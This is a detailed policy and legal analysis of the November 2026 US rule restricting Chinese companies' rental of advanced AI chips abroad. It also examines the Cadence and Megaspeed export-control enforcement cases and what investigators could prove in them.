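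The two sides are partly worried about different dangers. Limits on the power and number of chips can help keep China from overtaking the United States in AI, even if nobody knows what the chips compute, though a cap of half the American total is generous. Those limits do little to stop a particular weapons or intelligence project. The Chinese researchers who adapted Llama 2 for military intelligence could have used a single eight-chip server, and a company with 10,000 H200s has enough for 1,250 such servers.

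## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies

BIS would probably refuse Alibaba a license for H200s in Malaysia, but Alibaba could rent chips there from a local company that had bought them for its own data center. Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to restrict such rentals. With one exception, the restriction does not depend on what the Chinese customer computes.

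The rule was written outside BIS, which credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, in its press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Following an executive order, the rule also replaces the term "artificial intelligence," used in earlier rules, with "Super Intelligence," but it covers the same chips.

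### Which sales need a license

An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

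This clause counts only the part of the data center that serves these customers. The 2,000 H200s in the Norwegian sale have a combined TPP of nearly 32 million. If the Norwegian firm rents 700 of them to the developer in Beijing, it supplies about 11.1 million and the sale needs no license under this clause. If it rents out 800, it supplies about 12.7 million and the sale needs one. The Texas company can work out the total from its invoice, but only the Norwegian firm can tell it how many chips the developer will get.

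A data center with only 700 H200s and no link to other data centers cannot reach the limit, even if all its customers are Chinese.

The limit's effect depends heavily on whether it applies to each customer or to all customers together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in others. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H200s from the same provider, they would have a combined 15.8 million, though none would have more than 1.6 million. A cautious provider would apply the limit to the combined total.

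The limit also applies across "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Norwegian firm ran two linked sites and rented the developer 400 H200s at each, it would be over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

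The developer could still stay under the limit by renting 700 H200s from each of five unrelated providers in different countries. It would then have 3,500 chips with a combined TPP of about 55 million, but no provider would supply more than 11.1 million. Training one model across all five sites would be slow because the chips exchange data constantly, but the developer could train a separate model at each site or use the chips for inference. Each provider would know only about its own 700 chips. If the developer connected the sites with its own software, BIS might argue that they had become linked, but the providers might not know about the connection either.

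The clause also covers indirect access. A Singapore company with no Chinese owners might rent 2,000 chips from the Norwegian firm and then rent them to the developer in Beijing. The developer's access would still count. The Norwegian firm would deal only with the Singapore company, so it would have to ask who that company's customers are.

Companies cannot avoid the clause by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR's de minimis rule usually exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't rely on it if they know of a use that section 744.24 restricts.

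BIS decides these applications case by case but still presumes denial for Chinese-owned data centers, so a Chinese company that wants chips abroad has a better chance if it rents them than if it owns the data center. This may be deliberate, because an independent owner can be asked for records and has its own supply of chips to protect.

### How much computing the limit allows

The table shows how many chips a data center can devote to Chinese customers without exceeding the 12 million limit. It uses the speeds in Nvidia's data sheets, without the shortcut that skips zeros.

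| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Their combined 16-bit speed, in petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,840 | 757 | 750 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 750 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 500 |

In eight-chip servers, that is 94 servers of H200s, 41 of B200s or 27 of B300s.

Nvidia made the B300 faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly for inference, but not at 16-bit arithmetic. The faster 4-bit arithmetic alone raises the chip's TPP by half. Under the same limit, a customer that trains with 16-bit numbers therefore gets a third less computing power from B300s than from B200s, while a customer that can train with 4-bit numbers gets the same amount from either chip.

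How much could a company train on 757 H200s? Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta reported that its Llama 3 models used between 38 and 43 percent of the chips' maximum speed. At 40 percent, for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the total is:

757 × 990 trillion × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = about 2.3 trillion trillion operations

DeepSeek's V3 model offers a comparison. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 uses 37 billion of its numbers to process each token, a short piece of text, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per number per token, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections:

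6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 trillion trillion operations

So 757 H200s could do about 70 percent of V3's training in 90 days and all of it in a little over four months. DeepSeek took less than two months with 2,048 chips. A Chinese company can still rent, without a license, enough computing power to train a model that would have been among the world's best at the end of 2024. It would need more time than DeepSeek did and would have little capacity left for the experiments that come before a final run. DeepSeek's published figures don't include those experiments.

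The limit slows larger projects much more. The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 100 trillion trillion operations. At the same rate, 757 H200s would take more than ten years to perform that many operations.

TPP measures speed, so a limit stated in TPP doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A company that rents 757 H200s for a year does far more computing than one that rents 800 for an afternoon, but only the second exceeds 12 million TPP. Exporters can count chips more easily than they can forecast how many hours a customer will use them. But commercial cloud customers often rent extra chips for short periods, so a provider that wants to stay within the limit has to monitor how many chips are rented at its busiest hour.

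### Customers who arrive after the chips

Cloud providers often buy chips before they have found customers for all of them. If a data center exceeds the limit only later, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. This applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale, such as one that bought the data center secondhand.

In this situation, the party that must apply usually has the facts. The Norwegian firm knows how many chips each customer rents and can look up where its customers are based. The original exporter may never hear of the change.

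Under the BIS rule, a data center that was supplying more than the limit to Chinese companies before November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue, "or face future export restrictions." Applying by that date may not be enough. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, so many providers will have to apply before BIS has decided whether to change the limit.

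BIS probably threatens future restrictions because existing rentals are hard to penalize legally. An existing rental involves no new shipment and no change of use, so there may be no export or transfer to penalize. BIS can still make it harder for the data center to buy more chips. That would matter more to a provider that replaces its equipment every few years than to one that plans to serve Chinese customers until its present chips wear out.

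### Headquarters instead of purpose

Under the May 2025 statement, the Norwegian firm could train the Chinese shopping company's chatbot without a license. Section 744.24 requires a license for the same work once it uses more than 757 H200s. The same limit applies to inference, which the statement didn't directly cover. A Chinese car maker that rents 800 H200s to simulate crashes is over the limit even if it trains no model.

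BIS justified this on the grounds that access on this scale "can be used to train and run" models capable of supporting military and intelligence work. That is true of almost any large group of advanced chips. In effect, BIS now looks at the size of the service and the nationality of the customer instead of trying to separate harmful projects from harmless ones in advance. It can still consider purpose when it decides on an application.

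This makes the rule much easier to apply. Company registers, contracts and bills usually show where a customer is based and how many chips it rents, and an investigator can read them without understanding AI. It also means that many harmless projects need a license. Some companies' headquarters are hard to determine. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A company that moves this way and has no Chinese parent may fall outside the clause, even though its founders and engineers have not changed.

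The exception, however, depends on what the chips are used for. The rule requires no license for "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products or videos to show each user, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. These systems are among the largest uses of AI chips at Chinese internet companies. ByteDance needs them for its video apps, but it also develops a chatbot, Doubao, and the same chips can be used for both.

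Suppose a Malaysian provider rents 2,000 H200s to a Chinese online retailer, which uses 1,500 of them to recommend products and 500 to train a chatbot. If the recommender does not count toward the limit, only the chatbot's chips do, at about 7.9 million, and the provider needs no license. If the retailer then reassigns 300 chips from the recommender to the chatbot, the total that counts rises to 12.7 million, and the provider may need a license. Because the chips stay in place and the retailer's bill is the same, the provider might learn of the change only if the retailer reported it or the provider could tell the two workloads apart.

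The distinction was clearer when recommenders worked less like language models. Older recommenders use much of their computing time to look up stored figures about users and products in very large tables, while language models use most of theirs to multiply numbers. But companies have begun to build recommenders much like language models. In 2025, the Chinese video company Kuaishou described a recommender called OneRec, which generates a list of videos somewhat as a chatbot generates a sentence. OneRec is plainly a commercial recommender, but a company that claimed the exception for a language model could describe its work in similar terms.

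The exception could also be difficult to apply to a model with two uses. A shopping assistant that answers questions and suggests products is partly a recommender, and its operator would have an obvious reason to describe it as one. An exporter's safest course is to ignore the exception and count every chip that a Chinese customer rents. This means applying for some unnecessary licenses, but the exporter won't have to find out what customers use the chips for.

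### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on a rental that shows how much the new rule changes. Aivres, a California server company, had sold 32 racks holding 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Indosat put them in a data center in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai company that planned to use them for AI models in finance and in scientific work such as drug discovery. INF Tech said it did no research with military applications.

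| Rule | Fact that decides the case | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 supercomputer clause | The computer is in Indonesia | No |
| May 2025 statement on training | No known weapons or military-intelligence purpose | No |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | INF Tech is based in Shanghai and rents far more than 12 million TPP | Yes |

The racks might have escaped the supercomputer clause even in Shanghai. Nvidia's data sheet gives each rack 2.88 petaflops with 64-bit numbers and 5.76 with 32-bit numbers. Multiplied by 32, that is about 92 and 184 petaflops, a little below the limits of 100 and 200, not counting the ordinary processors in the racks. (The chips would have needed a license for Shanghai anyway, because of what they are.)

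The May 2025 statement comes closer to applying. If the Journal's account is right, an American company supplied advanced chips to a provider so that a Chinese company could train models on them, which is the first activity on BIS's list. But the account doesn't establish the purpose that the statement also requires. Software that searches for new drugs can in principle search for poisons, but a seller wouldn't know from that alone that INF Tech would use it that way. To go further, an investigator would have needed evidence about INF Tech's actual models or who would receive them.

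Under the November 2026 rule, the models don't matter. The chips in these racks are a slightly faster version of the B200, with a TPP of about 40,000:

2,304 × 40,000 = about 92 million

That is nearly eight times the limit. Aivres would need a license if it knew, when it shipped the racks, that a company based in Shanghai would rent them. A drug-discovery model is not a recommender, so the exception would not apply. The sale would now also need a license because of its destination. BIS separately requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies if the exporter reports its shipments.

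If Indosat was still supplying all the racks to INF Tech when the rule took effect, it has until February 17 to get a license or reduce the service. Four racks come to about 11.5 million, so INF Tech could keep those without a license while Indosat found other customers for the remaining 28. An inspector could check this from Indosat's contracts and account records, but they would not show whether a new customer was renting on INF Tech's behalf.

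### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

Chinese companies could use American chips outside China either by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or by renting them. In its guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 end-user control still required a license for sales to these subsidiaries.

Crowell & Moring explains that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had lifted only requirements based on a chip's destination, and only for sales that did not involve companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Exporters therefore had to find out who ultimately owned their customers, wherever those customers were.

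According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, genuine data center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR could go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips they already had. Crowell & Moring add that this assurance held only "until further notice." Less than six months later, the November rule set its 90-day deadline. That deadline also appears to apply to a Chinese company's own data center abroad if it supplies its parent with more than the limit.

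The guidance dealt with purchases. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals open to challenge. Those assertions matter because the government generally has five years to bring a civil export case. If sales like the one to Indosat needed a license in 2024 or 2025, the sellers could face penalties until the end of the decade.

BIS has a possible argument in the wording of the 2023 control, which it describes as requiring a license for advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. If an Indonesian company buys racks because a Shanghai company has agreed to rent them, the racks were arguably for the Shanghai company from the start. BIS also calls the new clause "a logical extension of existing controls," which makes the change sound small.

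The evidence that the 2023 control did not cover rentals is stronger, at least for ordinary commercial ones. Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, relies on the 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing, and in 2023 BIS was still considering what to do about rentals. If the 2023 control had already covered them, BIS would have had little need for a new clause, a new limit and a grace period for existing services. A company could use this evidence to show that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law.

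A seller would be in a weaker position if the Indonesian company existed only on paper and the Shanghai company controlled the data center. That would look like a disguised sale to the Shanghai company, and the 2009 opinion's protection for people who provide computing as a service doesn't cover hiding a buyer.

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. BIS dropped the control on model weights, so the Norwegian firm can generally send a finished civilian model to a customer in Beijing without a license for the weights, even if it needed one for the chips that trained the model.

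### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting American chips, but Section 744.24 applies only to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. It therefore appears to leave out chips bought and used in the United States, which has more of them than any other country. A developer in Beijing can apparently still rent 10,000 chips from a data center in Virginia that bought them domestically, without anyone needing a license under this clause. American providers remain subject to the restrictions on support for weapons and military intelligence.

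A bill that the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, could close this gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. BIS could then control the rental itself, wherever the chips were, without having to identify an export.

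The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as the senators behind the Senate version. The November rule does not depend on the bill, because BIS already has the power to control the chips.

The bill also matters to the argument about earlier rentals. Its supporters say BIS's powers have a gap, which implies that BIS could not previously treat a rental as an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill aims to clarify that the law covers certain kinds of remote access to computers in the United States. If the bill only clarifies the law, it is weaker evidence that a gap existed.

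Even with this power, BIS would have to decide which rentals to restrict. It could again set a TPP limit, or it could restrict rentals based on their purpose. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*, expects that cloud companies would have to verify customers more thoroughly and keep records of individual transactions. Those records would show who rented what, but not necessarily what the customer ran.

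### Supporters, cloud companies and foreign governments

Supporters of the rule argue that it makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip if it can rent the same one. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. The argument is sound for training, because a model trained in Jakarta is no weaker than one trained in Shanghai. But an independent owner can cut off a company that rents its chips, while nobody outside China can switch off chips in a Chinese company's own building.

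The institute also accepts that such controls hurt American competitiveness and innovation. Cloud companies have made that objection to export controls for years. When the Biden administration was preparing the Diffusion Rule, Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, wrote that it would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. The November rule is narrower, since a provider with no large Chinese customers can mostly operate as before outside the five countries. Providers in Southeast Asia that built data centers to serve Chinese customers have more to lose. Some could replace American chips with Chinese ones, although Chinese manufacturers have had trouble making enough for their own market.

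The rule also puts pressure on the governments of countries with such data centers. BIS said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. To curb smuggling, Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 for anyone who sends high-performance American AI chips out of the country or through it. But a rental sends only data across the border, so the permit system would not reveal it. To satisfy Washington, Malaysia might have to ask its data centers about their customers, which include companies from China, its largest trading partner.

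In May 2025, after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's Commerce Ministry said anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian provider that asks a Chinese customer about its owners and then refuses to serve it could face a similar accusation. The customer might also refuse to answer, which would be a red flag for an American exporter.

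The rule may suit Beijing's policy of favoring domestic chips for inference, since Chinese companies that can rent fewer American chips abroad have more reason to use Chinese ones. They would still want American chips for training, and the limit lets them rent enough from each provider to train a model of DeepSeek V3's size.

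## What investigators could establish in the Cadence and Megaspeed cases

Two cases give some idea of which facts US investigators can prove about a customer in Asia. Cadence Design Systems, a California company, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty over sales of chip-design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, has been under investigation since 2024. As of November 24, 2026, no charges against it had been reported.

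### Cadence and a customer with two names

Cadence makes electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the hardware and software that engineers use to design and test chips. BIS put NUDT on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, over its supercomputers. The same day, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues in the United States and China that sales to the university would now require licenses. Cadence never applied for one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence kept selling to the university, which used the name Central South CAD Center (CSCC).

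Cadence employees knew that the customer was NUDT. In May 2015 the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to call it CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive." Staff of the Chinese subsidiary installed equipment on the university's campus in Changsha, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence. Some employees hid the connection from the company's compliance staff. In October 2019 one of them told another to recall a weekly email about customers and resend it without a reference to the People's Liberation Army. The sales staff earned commissions, which gave them a reason to keep the customer.

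Cadence exported tools to CSCC at least 59 times before it ended the relationship in September 2020. It then agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a processor designer that some employees regarded as effectively the same organization. Cadence supplied Phytium until February 2021, and BIS added Phytium to the Entity List that April.

Cadence agreed to pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and more than $95 million in civil ones. Each agency credited part of what the company paid the other, so the total was $140.6 million. Prosecutors set the criminal fine 20 percent below the maximum. Cadence had not reported the sales voluntarily and had not volunteered some relevant messages and interviews with employees in China. But it had agreed to pause the legal deadline for bringing charges, which helped the government because the earliest sales were ten years old.

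The case depended on the buyer's identity. Prosecutors had to connect CSCC with the university, and as evidence they had emails, a campus address and employees who had worked there. They did not have to show which chips the university designed with the tools or what those chips later computed.

The closest thing to evidence about use is a presentation that an employee of the Chinese subsidiary wrote for a sales meeting in March 2016. The employee explained that the US had "embargoed" four Chinese supercomputer centers because the Tianhe machines contained American processors and, the US believed, were being used to simulate nuclear explosions. So at least some employees knew why the university was on the list.

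If BIS had never listed the university, prosecutors would probably have needed an end-use clause, such as the one on nuclear weapons. To simulate a nuclear explosion, the university would have had to use Cadence's tool to design a processor, build the processor into a supercomputer and run the simulation on it. Prosecutors would have had to show that Cadence knew of that plan, or of a high probability of it, when it shipped the tool. The 2016 presentation would have helped them, but engineers can also use the tool to design telephone processors.

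The alias still allowed the sales to continue for more than five years. Other listed buyers have used intermediaries. In 2024 BIS listed several companies that it accused of buying goods for a Pakistani military research organization, which had been on the list since 2014 (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

### Two governments investigate Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, a company registered in Singapore in 2015, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In a letter asking Commerce to look into the company, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) called it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. According to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. The 2015 date probably refers to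 the legal entity and the 2023 date to its present business. Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed's history matches one of the red flags that BIS published in May 2025, which covers customers that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or bought many more afterward. BIS was already investigating the company by then. The US government set out its account in *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), four days after Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The table combines the two accounts.

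| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and opens an inquiry |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own investigation of Megaspeed and other companies |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 24, 2025 | BIS agents carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview Huang, then its chief executive; Singapore's police interview her the same day and take her passport |
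| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence that Huang committed an offense over the declarations, and return her passport |
| November 16, 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their joint statement |

The two governments describe the June 2025 check differently. The joint statement calls it an "enforcement action" that BIS agents carried out with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore calls it a voluntary check and says this was how it first learned of American interest in the company. If so, the Americans had been investigating for months without telling the government best placed to question Megaspeed's staff.

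Neither government has published what the agents found. The number of servers there were to inspect is also unclear. The Singaporean ministry said the servers under investigation passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. If the agents visited only the company's office, they could read documents and question Huang but not count most of the chips.

Singapore's police were investigating whether companies had broken Singaporean law by falsely declaring where the servers were going. Singapore does not enforce American export controls. The police suspected that the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another country, and to check this they needed records from the countries of origin and final destination. Some of those records belonged to Supermicro, an American server maker. Singapore says that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that the Justice Department and the FBI have provided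 little help, though Singapore has asked repeatedly since July 2025.

The police could not prove that Huang had committed an offense connected with the declarations, and they did not decide whether anyone had broken US law. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

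### Why Commerce stepped back

News organizations have given different accounts of what happened to Commerce's inquiry after June 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, summarizes a New York Times report that Commerce stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused because the Justice Department asked it to. The joint statement confirms only that Justice took the lead. It complains of inaccurate reporting but, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) points out, does not identify the reports.

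Both accounts could be true. A lawyer may have objected to Commerce's inquiry, and prosecutors may separately have wanted it to stop to avoid interfering with a criminal case. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged how Commerce handled restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

The case drew wide attention in November 2026 after reports that Huang had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and had helped smuggle chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Reuters could not verify the reports, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

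On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed, several related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, which is based on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will be involved in diverting chips. BIS did not have to prove that any chip had been diverted. Suppliers now need a license to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

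This came 17 months after the end-use check. Nvidia's "no sell" list bound only Nvidia, so until November other suppliers could sell to Megaspeed without a license unless another rule required one. A company that knowingly supplies Megaspeed under another name would now be in much the same position as Cadence.

### What the contract records reveal

Evertiq cites earlier reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total includes refundable deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure sales. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licenses.

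Some of the largest equipment purchases were from Aivres, the California company that also supplied INF Tech's racks in Jakarta. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. The main orders that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded were:

| Equipment | Price | Chips, assuming 8 per server and 72 per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 3,450 servers with H100s (two orders) | $843 million | 27,600 |
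| 3,066 servers with H200s (two orders) | $746 million | 24,528 |
| 249 GB300 "computing modules" | $804 million | 17,928 |

The GB300 modules are probably whole racks of 72 chips, since they cost about $3.2 million each, close to the roughly $3.1 million Aivres charged for each of the racks in Jakarta. The order is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A server maker may already have had the chips, or may have expected to get them from Nvidia for its own use. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to Aivres.

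Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, appears repeatedly as a customer for computing power. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, under an agreement that runs until March 2028. Another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by February 28, 2026. Dividing this by the number of racks in the July order gives a round figure:

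44,820 ÷ 249 = 180

Nvidia's data sheet lists a GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, without the shortcut that skips zeros. So Megaspeed almost certainly ordered the 249 racks to rent them to Alibaba. An order for older chips can be matched to an agreement in the same way. One of the H200 orders is for 2,248 servers, and a $445 million agreement with Apex covers 2,248 modules.

These matches identify a likely customer from two columns of figures, without access to the machines. Under section 744.24, the matches would be strong evidence, because the 249 racks have a combined TPP at least 80 times the limit for Chinese customers. But that rule took effect only in November 2026. For 2024 and 2025, prosecutors would have to use the older rules, under which it is much less clear whether renting to a Chinese company required a license.

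### Where the chips are, who used them and for what

Each possible charge depends on a different fact about the chips.

| Question | What is public | Legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Contracts for data centers in Southeast Asia; a loan filing for one rack in Shanghai | Whether someone sent them to China without a license |
| Who used them? | Alibaba's subsidiary agreed to rent capacity | Whether someone bought them on behalf of a Chinese company |
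| What did the users compute? | Nothing about particular jobs | Whether the work served weapons or military intelligence |

The records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed arranged for enough electricity to run its equipment in Malaysia, and they do not show hardware reaching China. At about 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server and 135 kilowatts for each GB300 rack, the orders in the table would need about 100 megawatts. Megaspeed recorded an agreement for 96 megawatts at one Malaysian site, a proposal for 100 megawatts at another, and several smaller leases. This suggests that it planned to run the chips there, although a company could also sign a lease to make a false destination look real.

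Bloomberg found evidence of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, at a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the equipment included a GB300 rack. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of about $14 million. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the filing for the pledge gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database.

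*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that the serial number led to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. The serial number is good evidence that a restricted rack reached Shanghai, since a borrower has little reason to invent one that a bank can check. It is weaker evidence against Megaspeed, whose known GB300 order was with Aivres rather than Gigabyte. Shuoyao said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation."

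Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that Huang left in August 2025, that it has cooperated with US authorities, and that it has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. An inventory could show where the chips are now, especially if investigators compared the serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records, but it would not show who had been using them.

Alibaba's contracts make it the obvious candidate for the final user, but it is also a cloud provider and could have rented the capacity to others. Reuters found nothing in the records about who the final users were or whether Chinese companies had accessed the machines remotely. Megaspeed's bills would name Apex, so to identify the users, investigators would need Alibaba's own account records, many of which are probably in China. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says that Apex never diverted restricted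 chips (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

Investigators could also build a case on ownership. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, the 2023 end-user control required a license for its advanced chips wherever they were and whoever rented them. Investigators could use company registers, bank records and messages about who gave the orders to prove that the parent was Chinese. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, so the records are spread over several countries.

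No public evidence connects a particular computing job on Megaspeed's chips with weapons or military intelligence. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but that is weak evidence about any one model. To rely on the May 2025 training statement, a prosecutor would need to find out what Alibaba or its customers trained, what the model was for, and what Megaspeed or its suppliers knew about it. The prosecutor would not need this information to prove that a rack went to Shanghai without a license.

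Nvidia told Reuters that it was cooperating with congressional investigations, had answered the government's request for documents, and complied with export controls. Its records could be very useful for tracing chips, but Nvidia would not normally know what the renters ran on them.

### Penalties and chip smuggling cases

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a criminal violation. Smuggling goods out of the United States is punishable by up to 10 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction and bar a company from American exports.

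For a criminal conviction under the act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal. BIS can usually impose a civil fine without proving any knowledge, so a seller that shipped to NUDT by honest mistake could still be fined. But end-use clauses include knowledge as part of the rule, so BIS must prove it even in a civil case.

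According to the joint statement, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations by November 2026. In one of them, prosecutors accused two US citizens and two Chinese nationals of illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China, according to MLex's *US charges US, Chinese citizens in AI chip scheme* (2025). Prosecutors have also charged three former Supermicro employees with conspiring to ship AI servers to China. Supermicro responded that it was committed to protecting American technology, according to PC Gamer's *Supermicro 'committed to protecting America’s advanced technologies and intellectual property'*.

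The U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives a better idea of the evidence in such cases. After officials detained a shipment of Nvidia chips, a defendant named Yuan allegedly directed discussions about what story his company could tell to get the chips released and took part in conversations about lying to the authorities about the final customer. The government charged him with conspiring to violate the 2018 act and another defendant, Gong, with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country.

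These cases depend on the type of chip, its destination and the lies people told to get it there. Investigators can establish these facts by opening the crate, reading the shipping papers and searching the defendants' phones.

None of the well-known prosecutions relies on the supercomputer clause or the May 2025 training statement. A less prominent case may rely on one of them, since BIS settles some matters with little publicity. But prosecutors have little reason to use either if they can avoid it. The most powerful chips already need a license for China, so proving that they were for a supercomputer would take more work and add little to the case. A case based on the training statement would require proof of the model's purpose.

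### Inspectors abroad

Smuggling cases can begin with a crate at an American port, but for chips that were exported lawfully, BIS depends more on end-use checks like the one at Megaspeed. It completed roughly 1,500 such checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, covering goods of every kind, including machine tools and aircraft parts. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad. One covered both Southeast Asia and Australia, where much of the data center construction for Chinese customers was happening. Visiting agents and embassy staff also carry out checks.

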